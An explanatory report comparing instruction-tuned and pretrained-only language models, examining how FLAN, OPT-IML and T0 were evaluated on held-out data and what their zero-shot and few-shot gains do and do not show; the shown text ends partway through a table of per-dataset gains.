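# Instruction-tuned versus pretrained-only language models: what held-out evaluation can and cannot establish

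## Pretrained-only models, instruction-tuned models and zero-shot tests

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given the text so far. Developers pretrain the model by running it over a very large body of text, comparing its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. The model learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but pretraining doesn't specifically teach it to carry out requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave LaMDA-PT, a pretrained-only Google model with 137 billion parameters, the sentence "The dog runs." and an instruction to translate it into French. The model continued with "The dog runs after the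 cat".

Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training meant to fix this. Researchers take existing datasets with known answers, such as translations or movie reviews marked positive or negative, phrase each example as an instruction, and train the pretrained model to produce the answers. A model released without this separate round is called a pretrained-only model, or base model, although since about 2023 its pretraining text may also contain instruction data.

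Wei and colleagues used FLAN, their tuned version of LaMDA-PT, to argue that tuning a model on some tasks also improves its performance on tasks left out of the tuning. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve kinds of task, tuned LaMDA-PT on all kinds but one and tested it on the kind left out, repeating this for each kind they wanted to test. FLAN beat its base model on most datasets. But on seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which involve finishing a sentence, it did better on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so tuning on instructions added little.

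In *OPT-IML* (2022), Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta AI ran a similar experiment with far more tasks. They started from OPT, a family of openly released base models roughly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, and tuned the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Tuning used about 2 billion tokens, 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget. OPT and OPT-IML are now outdated, but they remain a useful example because Iyer and colleagues documented the tuning data, explained which datasets they held out, and reported the scores of base and tuned models side by side.

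### From a dataset row to a training example

In an entailment task, the goal is to decide whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In one row of the CommitmentBank, a small entailment dataset, the premise is a transcribed conversation about riding an exercise bike, in which a speaker says, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it", and a label gives the correct answer.

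Wei and colleagues turned this row into an instruction by putting its two texts into a template, which is fixed wording with gaps to fill. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. This one contains the premise and then the question "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?" The question is followed by the word OPTIONS and three choices: "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". All of this text is the source, and the answer, "No", is the target.

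The exercise-bike question can be a training example or a test item, depending on how the tasks are split. Wei and colleagues trained a separate FLAN for each kind of task they tested, so they used entailment examples to train the version tested on translation but held them out for the version tested on entailment. Iyer and colleagues kept entailment out of the tuning of their main OPT-IML models altogether, so the question can only be a test item for those models.

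During tuning, the training procedure adjusts the parameters so as to lower a single number, the loss. Iyer and colleagues define it as follows:

L(D; θ) = −Σ_i Σ_j log p_θ(t_ij | s_i, t_i,<j)

Here D is the tuning dataset and θ stands for the model's parameters. The index i runs over the examples, and j over the tokens of each example's answer. The source of example i is s_i, the j-th token of its target is t_ij, and t_i,<j stands for the target tokens before that one. The term p_θ(…) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the instruction and the answer tokens before it. Suppose the tuning data contains an entailment row like this one and "No" is a single token. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2, the row adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. A longer answer adds one term for each token.

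The sum has no terms for the source. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum over every token of a text, so instruction tuning is next-word prediction with the loss computed only on the answer. Iyer and colleagues even included text from OPT's pretraining corpus as 5% of the tuning mix, formatted as examples with an empty source and the whole text as target. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis on training after the pretraining stage, still defines the loss over the answer alone. In classification data the answers are a handful of short strings, so a model can lower its loss considerably just by learning which strings count as answers.

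Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably to mean one dataset together with its prompts. A category is a group of tasks of the same kind, such as entailment, question answering or summarisation. They assembled 1,991 tasks from eight earlier collections and sorted them into more than 100 categories. The same data can appear in several collections in different formats. For example, a question from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, appears in four of them. The expected answer is the digit "1" in one collection and the full sentence "The bomb exploded." in the other three.

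### Prompts with and without examples, and two ways of scoring

The terms zero-shot and few-shot describe the prompt at test time. They come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task and the question. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the original illustration: "Translate English to French", then "cheese", then an arrow for the model to continue from. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples between the description and the question, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". Neither prompt changes the model's parameters. The examples can help a good deal, as on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, where GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

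Researchers have not used the term "zero-shot" consistently. Wei and colleagues learned by email that the GPT-3 team's "zero-shot" prompts for two reading tests contained solved examples from the same passage as the question. A worse ambiguity is that the term normally means only that the prompt has no solved examples, while the training data may have contained thousands of them.

Zero-shot prompts also put base models at a disadvantage that has little to do with knowledge. *ListQA* (2026), a test in which models list facts, uses few-shot prompts for base models because, with a zero-shot prompt, a failure to follow the requested format would look the same as missing knowledge.

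Under likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each listed option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, so a malformed reply is impossible. Wording can still distort the result. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes and leave little for the exact string "yes". They added the list of options to the prompt to reduce this problem.

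A zero-shot prompt may not be enough for a base model. With FLAN's templates, zero-shot OPT scores 8.9% on the CommitmentBank, where random guessing would get 33.3%. The 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models get identical scores on this test and on each of the six other three-option entailment tests that Iyer and colleagues ran with these templates. Both models likely give the highest probability to the same option almost every time, whatever the question, since models so different in size would be unlikely to match to the decimal if they were weighing up the sentences.

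In free generation, the model writes its own answer. In Iyer and colleagues' tests, it wrote until it produced an end marker or reached 256 tokens. The evaluators compared the text with a reference answer by exact match or by Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap. A correct answer can score badly if it takes an unexpected form or would come after the token limit. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, tested the base and tuned versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 192 tokens, the base model scored 1.0% and the tuned model 14.0%. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens, the base model had room to finish its working and scored 24.0%, while the tuned model, which answers briefly, scored 14.5%.

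### The measured gain and what could produce it

The measured gain is the tuned model's score minus its base model's score on the same test. In the GSM8K case it is 13 points under the short limit and minus 9.5 under the long one. For the larger OPT-IML, tested zero-shot on the CommitmentBank with FLAN's templates, it is 75.4 minus 8.9, or 66.5 points. With the prompts OPT's developers used, the gain on the same dataset is 69.6 minus 46.4, or 23.2 points. The 66.5-point gain is not a measure of new skill at entailment, because a model that stopped favouring one option and guessed at random would gain 24 points.

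A gain of this sort could come from a general ability to follow instructions, a learned answer format, practice on a similar task, earlier exposure to the test items, or any combination of these.

If the gain comes from a general ability to follow instructions, then removing the instructions from tuning should reduce it. Wei and colleagues tested this on four kinds of held-out task. A model tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, one tuned with only a tag naming the dataset averaged about 47, and FLAN, tuned with full instructions, averaged 55.2. This is good evidence that the wording of the tuning data matters. It is less clear that the comparison isolates an ability to follow instructions, because the model tuned on bare inputs was first given instructions in the test, which is itself a handicap. On entailment, the tag-tuned model, tested with tags, scored higher than FLAN (60.2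 against 56.2). Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to the CommitmentBank, whose test set has just 56 items.

There is fairly strong evidence that much of the gain from instruction tuning comes from learning the answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model on one example per task and tested it by free generation on tasks outside the tuning set. On classification tasks, the share of replies that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and exact match rose from 12.78% to 43%. Picking a valid label at random scores 42.6%, so a model that had learned only the format and guessed would have done about as well. With 200 examples per task, exact match reached 52%, so the model had learned something beyond the format, though not a great deal. Kung and Peng also cut the task definitions down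 to the list of possible labels, or to nothing for tasks without labels, and the tuned models did almost as well. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, similarly found that performance fell substantially only when they deleted the description of the output, especially the labels.

This evidence is limited because Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and in free generation a base model can easily fail just by answering in the wrong form. Gan and colleagues, whose newer results also come from small models, tuned them on RTE, another entailment dataset, with the answers in a single format. Accuracy in that format rose by roughly 41 to 46 points, while accuracy in three other formats hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the models having learned a general entailment skill, but they were tuned on only one task, and tuning on a mixture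 of hundreds of tasks in assorted formats may well have a different effect.

Some evidence points the other way. In *ListQA*, where few-shot examples showed the base models the format, instruction-tuned models followed the format only marginally better but scored substantially higher on the content of their lists. Format therefore cannot fully explain their advantage there. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a comparison of base and tuned models, cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which tuning changed the models' internal representations as well as the surface of their replies. This is weaker evidence, because practice on a similar task would presumably change internal representations too.

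Practice on a similar task is hard to rule out, because tasks with different names can require nearly the same thing. Two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other, so Wei and colleagues removed the paraphrase datasets from tuning whenever they tested entailment. Iyer and colleagues treat entailment as a held-out category, but the tuning prompts they show include "Are these two sentences paraphrases of each other?", with "no" and "yes" as options. Tuning on such prompts may partly explain OPT-IML's gain on the exercise-bike question and others like it. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are partly subjective and that toxicity detection, for example, could be recast as entailment.

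A model can be exposed to test items in either round of training. If the items were in the pretraining text, the base and tuned models share the advantage, and subtracting one score from the other removes it, unless tuning makes memorised answers easier to elicit. Items in the tuning data help only the tuned model, so their effect is counted in the gain. Wei and colleagues searched LaMDA-PT's pretraining text for word sequences, mostly about 13 words long, that also occur in the test items. For the CommitmentBank, 53 of the 56 items had no such overlap, and FLAN scored 41.5% on those against 41.1% on the full set (with a single template), so copying does not explain its score there. Experimenters can guard against exposure by testing on new examples, and partly against practice by holding out new datasets or whole categories. None of these splits removes the effect of a learned answer format,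 because "yes" and "no" are answers in nearly every category.

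## Three ways to hold data out: new examples, new datasets, new kinds of task

How impressive a good test score is depends on what the tuning data contained, so the same score from OPT-IML would mean something different on IMDB, BoolQ and RTE. IMDB, a collection of film reviews each labelled positive or negative, was in OPT-IML's tuning data. BoolQ, which pairs a short passage with a yes/no question about it, was not, but many other question-answering datasets were. RTE is an entailment dataset, with items like the exercise-bike question, and the tuning data included no dataset labelled as entailment.

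### Definitions of the three settings

Let S be the set of tasks in the tuning data, and let X_t be the set of tuning examples of task t. Every task t has a category c(t), and c(S) is the set of categories of the tasks in S. Let x be a test example from a task u.

- In the supervised setting, u ∈ S but x ∉ X_u. The task is familiar and the example is new.
- In the cross-dataset setting, u ∉ S but c(u) ∈ c(S). The dataset is new, but the tuning data contained others of its kind.
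- In the cross-task setting, c(u) ∉ c(S). The tuning data contained nothing from that category.

For OPT-IML, a new IMDB review is a supervised test, BoolQ is a cross-dataset test and RTE is a cross-task test. Iyer and colleagues call these settings "fully supervised", "partially supervised" (or "partially held-out") and "fully held-out". They also use "cross-task generalization" for everything outside the supervised setting, including both BoolQ and RTE. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase only for tests on held-out categories. The narrower use is better, because good scores on BoolQ and on RTE support different claims.

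The evaluation setting depends on both the model and the dataset. Iyer and colleagues also trained a version, OPT-IML-Max, on all 1,991 of their tasks, including RTE. Testing that version on RTE therefore falls under the supervised setting, even if the prompt contains no solved examples.

The definitions also leave out pretraining. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the tuned model T0, points out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the data one would use to train a model to answer trivia questions. A base model may therefore have been trained on a task that is absent from the tuning data.

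### What a good score supports

A good score in the supervised setting shows that the model learned the task rather than just memorising the training examples. Most machine learning is evaluated this way, but the score is little evidence that the model follows instructions. A model trained on thousands of film reviews can label another one "positive" or "negative" without using the instruction. The comparison with the base model is also uneven, since only the tuned model has been trained on the task.

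The supervised setting is still useful for checking for regressions and for estimating an upper bound. Iyer and colleagues used it to make sure that changes to the tuning mix that improved performance on unfamiliar tasks did not reduce it on familiar ones. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples from each of their English test tasks and used its Rouge-L score, 74.3, as an estimated upper bound for models not trained on those tasks. Their instruction-tuned model scored 62.0.

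A good score on BoolQ would show somewhat more. BoolQ has its own writers and labelling habits, so the model can't rely on the quirks of a dataset it was tuned on. But it may have learned what sort of answer this kind of task calls for, which can raise its score a great deal. Iyer and colleagues kept two reasoning datasets, GSM8K and StrategyQA, out of tuning. Zero-shot Rouge-L on them averaged 2.4 when the tuning mix contained no other reasoning datasets with worked solutions, and 31.3 when such datasets made up 1% of it. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the reference answers, which here include the reasoning, so a model can score much higher by writing out some reasoning instead of a bare answer, whether or not the reasoning is right.

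RTE comes closest to testing the claim people usually want to make about instruction tuning, that a model can do a kind of task it has never practised by following a description of it. The cross-task setting rules out practice on other entailment datasets. The model may still have gained by learning the answer format, and much of the gain does come very quickly. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on the held-out ones. Scores rose from about 15 to over 35 after 10 training steps, or 160 examples. So few examples can hardly have taught the model a dozen new kinds of task. More likely, it could already do much of what the tests required and learned how to reply.

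### The construction of OPT-IML Bench

Iyer and colleagues drew the tasks in their collection, OPT-IML Bench, from eight sources. Super-NaturalInstructions is by far the largest, with 1,613 tasks. PromptSource, the prompt collection that grew out of the work on T0, has 280, CrossFit has 159 and FLAN has 70. The remaining sources are the T5 and ExMix collections, UnifiedSKG (tasks about tables and databases) and a set of 14 reasoning datasets. Because the collections overlap, Iyer and colleagues kept a task from CrossFit, ExMix or T5 only if no other collection had it. They took at most 100,000 examples per task, or 30,000 for tasks from FLAN.

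They started from the 76 categories in Super-NaturalInstructions and merged near-duplicates such as "hate speech detection" and "toxic language detection". Where another collection drew finer distinctions, as CrossFit does within question answering, they used the coarser category. This gave over 100 categories, but the number is approximate because they unified the labels by hand only for the evaluation tasks. For the tuning tasks, they roughly merged the original tags into 93 categories. They also searched the whole collection by hand for tasks that belonged in the held-out categories, since an entailment task left in the tuning set under an unusual tag would spoil the cross-task setting.

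The final split has 1,545 tuning tasks, 35 validation tasks (for choosing the tuning settings) and 87 test tasks. That is at least 324 fewer than 1,991, presumably because of filtering. Iyer and colleagues held out some categories entirely and divided the datasets of others between tuning and evaluation. For some of the tuning tasks, they set aside the original validation and test examples. They largely followed earlier papers in choosing what to hold out, so that they could compare scores. This is a sensible reason, but it means nobody chose the held-out categories for being far from the tuning data.

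| Setting | Validation tasks | Some of the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | SQuAD (question answering), CNN/DailyMail (summarisation), Blended Skill Talk (dialogue) | Spider (writing database queries) |
| Cross-dataset | RACE (question answering), Newsroom (summarisation), Civil Comments and Jigsaw (toxicity detection), GSM8K and StrategyQA (reasoning), MMLU (exam questions) | BoolQ, OpenBookQA and ARC (question answering) |
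| Cross-task | Stereotype detection, word analogy, cause and effect, grammar correction | Entailment (including RTE), coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), dialogue act recognition |

Some of these labels are doubtful. MMLU has no category in the list of validation tasks, although a test counts as cross-dataset only because of its category. Blended Skill Talk appears in the same list as fully supervised, but Iyer and colleagues include it in their comparison with T0, where they describe all the tasks as held out.

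Tasks in different categories can also share text. For example, a question-answering task and a question-rewriting task may come from the same source, which would give a model tuned on one an advantage on the other. Wang and colleagues therefore removed any training task built from the same dataset as a test task. Iyer and colleagues did the same and also searched for overlapping text. They excluded prompt templates that reverse a task, such as those where the model is given a question-answering dataset's answer and asked to write the question, because these templates move the data into another category.

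### The rules behind FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Wei and colleagues followed a stricter rule for FLAN. They grouped datasets into clusters (their word for categories), and a dataset can belong to several. They count a dataset u as unseen only if it shares no cluster with any dataset in the tuning set S. If C(t) is the set of clusters that dataset t belongs to, then C(u) ∩ C(t) must be empty for every t in S, whereas some earlier work had required only u ∉ S. Under the FLAN rule, BoolQ is unseen only for a model tuned without any reading comprehension datasets. They therefore needed several versions of FLAN, each trained for about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, and the published scores don't all come from a single model.

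T0 is one model with four held-out categories: entailment, coreference resolution, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). Webson and colleagues chose entailment because most people can do it without being taught. T0's tuning data also excluded every dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. A second version, T0+, added those datasets, and a third, T0++, also added most of SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests that includes BoolQ. The only held-out tasks for T0++ were entailment and some tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of deliberately unusual tests.

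Wang and colleagues picked 12 categories by hand to hold out, containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They then removed training tasks that shared a source with a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. Judging by their other counts, this seems to have removed about 160 English tasks, so shared sources are not a rare problem. OPT-IML's tuning data fully excludes only three of the 12 categories, and Iyer and colleagues tested on just those.

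The table shows which setting a test on each of the three example datasets would fall under. The FLAN entries are for the version tuned without the relevant cluster.

| Test dataset | OPT-IML | FLAN | T0 | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Supervised | Cross-task | Supervised | Supervised |
| BoolQ | Cross-dataset | Cross-task | Cross-dataset | Supervised |
| RTE | Cross-task | Cross-task | Cross-task | Cross-task |

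All of these rules divide data by kind of task, but tasks can also be alike in other ways. Wang and colleagues also labelled their tasks by language and by domain, such as politics or medicine, and note that researchers could use these labels to study other sorts of generalisation. A cross-task test may stay within a familiar domain. A model tuned on thousands of film reviews will probably do better on a new kind of question about film reviews than on the same kind of question about contracts.

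### The categories are a choice

Whether a dataset was in the tuning data is a matter of fact, at least once we settle what counts as the same dataset, but evaluators choose the function c that assigns datasets to categories. If each dataset had its own category, every new dataset would be a cross-task test, and if all datasets shared one category, none would be. Splitting a broad category into narrower ones can therefore turn cross-dataset results into cross-task results without changing the model or its scores.

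Webson and colleagues call their categorisation of tasks "fuzzy". They grouped datasets by format because they could find no clear boundary around skills such as common sense. Even so, they classified ARC, a set of school science questions, inconsistently. They put it under multiple-choice question answering when explaining the scheme, but under closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from memory, in their list of datasets. ReCoRD is nominally a question-answering dataset, but every question in it amounts to asking what something refers to, which is coreference resolution. They held ReCoRD out of T0's tuning data for other reasons, but considered it impractical to search every question-answering dataset for such questions.

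Researchers also disagree about whether to remove paraphrase data from tuning when testing entailment. Wei and colleagues removed it, but Webson and colleagues kept it in T0's tuning data because entailment runs in one direction, while paraphrase runs in both. When one of them checked RTE and another entailment dataset by hand, almost none of the entailed pairs were paraphrases. They also cite a 2020 study by Pruksachatkun and colleagues, in which training on paraphrases before training on RTE led to worse results than training on RTE alone.

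Neither reason is fully convincing. Practice at comparing two sentences and answering yes or no could help with entailment even if the right answers differ. And in the 2020 study the model later trained on RTE, so the result doesn't show how paraphrase practice affects a model that gets no entailment training. A direct test would tune the same model with and without paraphrase data and compare the scores on RTE.

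Besides paraphrase, OPT-IML's tuning data includes other tasks that closely resemble entailment. In one prompt, the model must judge whether a headline is correct for a given news article. This is very nearly an entailment question, with the article as premise and the headline as hypothesis, but its category is "text matching". The reasoning datasets include ProofWriter, in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and e-SNLI, which is the entailment dataset SNLI with written explanations added. Since SNLI is one of the test datasets, the rule on shared sources should have excluded e-SNLI from tuning, but a check of the category labels alone would have missed it.

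Rewording a task can also move it from one category to another. Toxicity detection becomes entailment, for instance, if the comment is the premise and "this comment is toxic" is the hypothesis. Webson and colleagues cite two papers from 2021, one that turned a range of datasets into yes/no questions and another that turned a range of datasets into entailment questions. Entailment can itself be recast as question answering. FLAN's template for the exercise-bike example is a yes/no question about a passage, which also describes BoolQ. OPT-IML's results on entailment count as cross-task only if entailment is a different kind of task from question answering, which OPT-IML was trained on extensively.

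Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the tasks into categories differently might change which tuning choices work best. Researchers could test this by regrouping the tasks, holding out different categories and tuning again. One run with the 30-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, so a large laboratory could do several.

Cross-task results are still useful. A gain on RTE shows that OPT-IML improved at entailment without training on datasets labelled as entailment. It does not show that the model had never trained on anything similar. This limitation matters more for entailment than for a task like grammar correction, which has fewer obviously related tasks in the tuning data.

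### Measuring similarity directly

An alternative to categories is to measure how similar each training example is to the test examples. He and colleagues did this with a small separate model that turns a text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It is close to 1 when the model represents the texts in nearly the same way. For each training example, they combined its average distance from the test examples with its distance from the nearest one.

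They then tuned LLaMA-2 on examples from 1,600 tasks in different orders, and measured its loss on tasks outside the training set. When the most similar examples came first, the test loss fell faster and further than with a random order. It fell least when the least similar examples came first. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks. This suggests that examples from one task can differ considerably in how much they help with another, which a category label can't show.

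The order of training could itself matter, so a second experiment is more informative. He et al. ranked over a million training examples in groups, each containing the nearest remaining example to each test example. One run used only examples from the far end of the ranking, while another started with distant examples and then moved on to near ones. The two loss curves were similar until about step 950, when the second run reached the near examples and its loss fell further. This is fairly good evidence that similar training examples help. He et al. conclude that the generalisation is not truly "zero-shot".

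I would not stretch this result too far.

The evidence has limits, most of which He and colleagues acknowledge. They ran only a few experiments, on one fairly small model, and measured loss instead of accuracy. They also assigned tasks to training and testing at random, though their data draws on both FLAN and T0's prompt collection, which share many datasets. Some of the "unseen" tasks may well be familiar datasets with different prompts, so the experiments show little about how much similarity matters when a whole category is missing. Text similarity is also a crude measure, since two prompts can be close merely because they share a topic or a template. He and colleagues write that earlier work has consistently found similarity to help, but in one of the two papers they cite for this, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) argue that data similarity is not enough to explain language model performance.

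Wang and colleagues found that performance on held-out categories grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, while going beyond 64 examples per task added almost nothing. This is usually taken to mean that variety teaches a model to follow instructions. But if similarity between training and test tasks matters, the gains may instead arise because each added task is another chance to include something close to the test task. Scores should then jump on particular kinds of test, rather than rise gradually on all of them as they would if the model were learning a general skill. When Iyer and colleagues went from 64 to 256 tuning tasks, the zero-shot score on cause and effect rose from 21.2 to 51.2, while the score on grammar correction hardly changed. This fits the second explanation, but it is weak evidence because each score comes from a single random draw of tasks.

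A better measure of distance would be how much training on one task improves performance on another. Researchers have measured this for smaller sets of tasks, and He and colleagues report that training on some tasks even harms performance on others. Doing this for all of OPT-IML Bench would take 1,545 tuning runs, each followed by tests on 87 tasks. Starting with a few pairs that we suspect are close, such as paraphrase and entailment, would take much less compute.

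## How much instruction tuning gained in each setting

Instruction tuning raised most of the scores reported by Wei et al. and Iyer et al., but by very different amounts. The 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML scored 65 points higher than its base model on one task included in its instruction tuning, and almost 48 points lower on one that was not included. An average over tasks can therefore be misleading, and at least one of the headline averages depends heavily on two datasets.

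### FLAN against GPT-3 and its own base model

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. These were all cross-task tests, and for each dataset Wei and colleagues used the template that had scored best on development data (examples set aside for making such choices). But GPT-3 is a different model with different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain from instruction tuning. On RTE, GPT-3 scored 63.5%, FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 73.3%, and FLAN averaged 78.3% over its templates, so about two thirds of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 was already present before tuning. On BoolQ, another dataset where FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin, LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN 80.2%, so tuning did not improve the score.

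Some of FLAN's largest gains over LaMDA-PT were in question answering. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.4% on OpenBookQA and from 42.0% to 61.7% on the harder part of ARC. On entailment, FLAN gained 21 points on the CommitmentBank but only 4 on one part of ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset.

Instruction tuning seems to have made little difference on most of the seven tests that mainly involve finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of them, but its losses were small. It dropped from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, it rose from 79.5% to 92.2%.

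Model size mattered more. Wei and colleagues also tuned versions of the base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out entailment, common-sense and closed-book question-answering tasks. Tuning helped the 68- and 137-billion-parameter models substantially, but the three smaller ones did worse after tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tuning tasks may use up a small model's capacity. They did not test this explanation, and other small models have improved on unfamiliar tasks after tuning, including Kung and Peng's 770-million-parameter T5.

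Iyer and colleagues report no such dependence on size, but they base this on models of 30 and 175 billion parameters. The smaller of these lies between the largest size at which tuning hurt Wei and colleagues' models and the smallest at which it helped. Iyer and colleagues also tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, whose zero-shot average on 14 standard datasets rose from 54.4% to 56.9%. Two entailment datasets produced all of that rise, and the average on the other twelve fell slightly. Tuning therefore helped this model little, but it did not cause the harm that Wei and colleagues found.

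### A practised task and two held-out ones

Iyer and colleagues tested OPT-IML on three tasks involving structured data. In Spider, the model writes a database query that answers a question. In DART, it turns database entries into a sentence. In MultiWoZ, it tracks what a customer has asked for during a conversation. Spider is a supervised test. Iyer and colleagues describe DART and MultiWoZ as held out, but don't say whether their whole categories were held out. The scores are Rouge-L, with the base model's first and OPT-IML's second.

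| Task | 30B, zero-shot | 30B, five-shot | 175B, zero-shot | 175B, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (supervised) | 19.2 → 84.3 | 43.2 → 81.3 | 34.0 → 85.3 | 50.5 → 84.0 |
| DART (held out) | 14.4 → 43.0 | 40.6 → 44.3 | 22.5 → 44.1 | 48.7 → 49.8 |
| MultiWoZ (held out) | 1.6 → 3.2 | 87.6 → 40.0 | 12.1 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 59.0 |

The large gain on Spider is mostly what one would expect from practice. Five solved examples more than double the smaller base model's score but leave it 38 points behind the tuned model. Rouge-L measures overlap with the wording of the correct query, so a score of 84 doesn't mean that 84% of the queries work. A query with one wrong column name can score high but may return the wrong data.

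On DART, instruction tuning raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score by 28.6 points when the prompt had no examples, but by only 3.7 points when it had five. This suggests that the base model could already turn data into sentences and mainly needed examples of the expected kind of answer. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on DART with FLAN, using a measure that counts shared single words. Tuning raised the zero-shot score from 11.3 to 45.5 but the few-shot score only from 56.0 to 57.9, even though FLAN's few-shot prompts contained more examples than the base model's.

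MultiWoZ is the clearest case of tuning doing harm. With five examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter base model scores 87.6 and OPT-IML 40.0. A purely zero-shot evaluation would have shown only a small gain, from 1.6 to 3.2. Iyer and colleagues report the drop without explaining it. The answers may follow a rigid format that the base model copies from the examples, and OPT-IML may have become worse at such copying because its tuning did not include prompts with solved examples. Reading a sample of its answers would probably show whether this is the cause.

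### Adding more tuning tasks

Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 1,531 tasks, for 2,000 steps each time, to test how the number of tuning tasks affects performance. Each smaller set was a random subset of the next larger one, and every set included the tasks used for the supervised tests. The figures below are this report's averages of the published category scores within each setting. They mix accuracy with Rouge-L, so only comparisons down a column are meaningful.

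| Tuning tasks | Cross-task, zero-shot | Cross-task, five-shot | Cross-dataset, zero-shot | Supervised, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

Extra tasks improved scores in both held-out settings, with most of the improvement coming before the number of tasks reached 1,024. They made no difference in the supervised setting, which is mildly reassuring because training on 1,500 other tasks could have lowered scores on the familiar ones. In the cross-task setting, the five-shot score rose by about 9 points, compared with 20 for the zero-shot score, so solved examples in the prompt can replace part of the benefit of the extra tasks.

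The cross-dataset column is harder to interpret. Almost all of its rise comes from question answering (15.3 to 65.1), toxicity detection (10.8 to 61.6) and, to a lesser extent, the exam questions in MMLU (25.4 to 39.3). Summarisation and reasoning did not improve. A random draw of 16 tasks may well have contained no toxicity dataset. If so, the toxicity test started as a cross-task test and became a cross-dataset test as the tuning set grew. Some of the improvement would then come from training on other toxicity datasets.

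A second experiment varied the number of categories, starting with the largest ones. The zero-shot cross-task average rose from 52.4 with four categories to 54.5 with all 93, a small improvement for such a large increase in variety. But the first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding categories to a training set with few tasks.

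Wei and colleagues started with one tuning cluster and increased the number to seven. The average on three held-out clusters kept improving, except when they added sentiment analysis. But each new cluster also brought new datasets. When they kept all seven clusters and went from one dataset per cluster to four, performance rose by almost 10%, while writing more templates for each dataset had little effect. The number of datasets clearly matters, but it is less certain whether the number of kinds of task matters separately, because neither team varied it while keeping the number of datasets fixed.

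### What the 14-task average consists of

The simplest comparison of OPT-IML with OPT uses the 14 datasets mentioned above. Iyer and colleagues took the datasets and prompts from OPT's original evaluation and scored the answers by likelihood. None of the datasets was in the tuning data, though it did include other datasets from some of the same categories. Average zero-shot accuracy rose from 59.2% to 66.3% at 30 billion parameters and from 61.4% to 68.2% at 175 billion.

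Iyer and colleagues published the score for each dataset but did not analyse how the gain is distributed. The gains below, and all figures derived from them, are this report's calculations.

| Dataset | Kind of task | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | Gain, 30B | Gain, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | Entailment | 28.6 | 82.1 | +53.5 | +23.2 |
| RTE | Entailment | 58.1 | 83.8 | +25.7 | +24.5 |
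| WSC | Coreference | 62.2 | 75.7 | +13.5 | +21.6 |
| WiC | Word sense | 50.2 | 57.1 | +6.9 | −0.5 |
| BoolQ | Question answering | 64.0 | 66.9 | +2.9 | +11.3 |
| ARC (challenge) | Question answering | 43.1 | 45.5 | +2.4 | +6.8 |
| MultiRC | Question answering | 6.1 | 7.7 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| ARC (easy) | Question answering | 63.9 | 64.9 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| COPA | Common sense | 84.0 | 85.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
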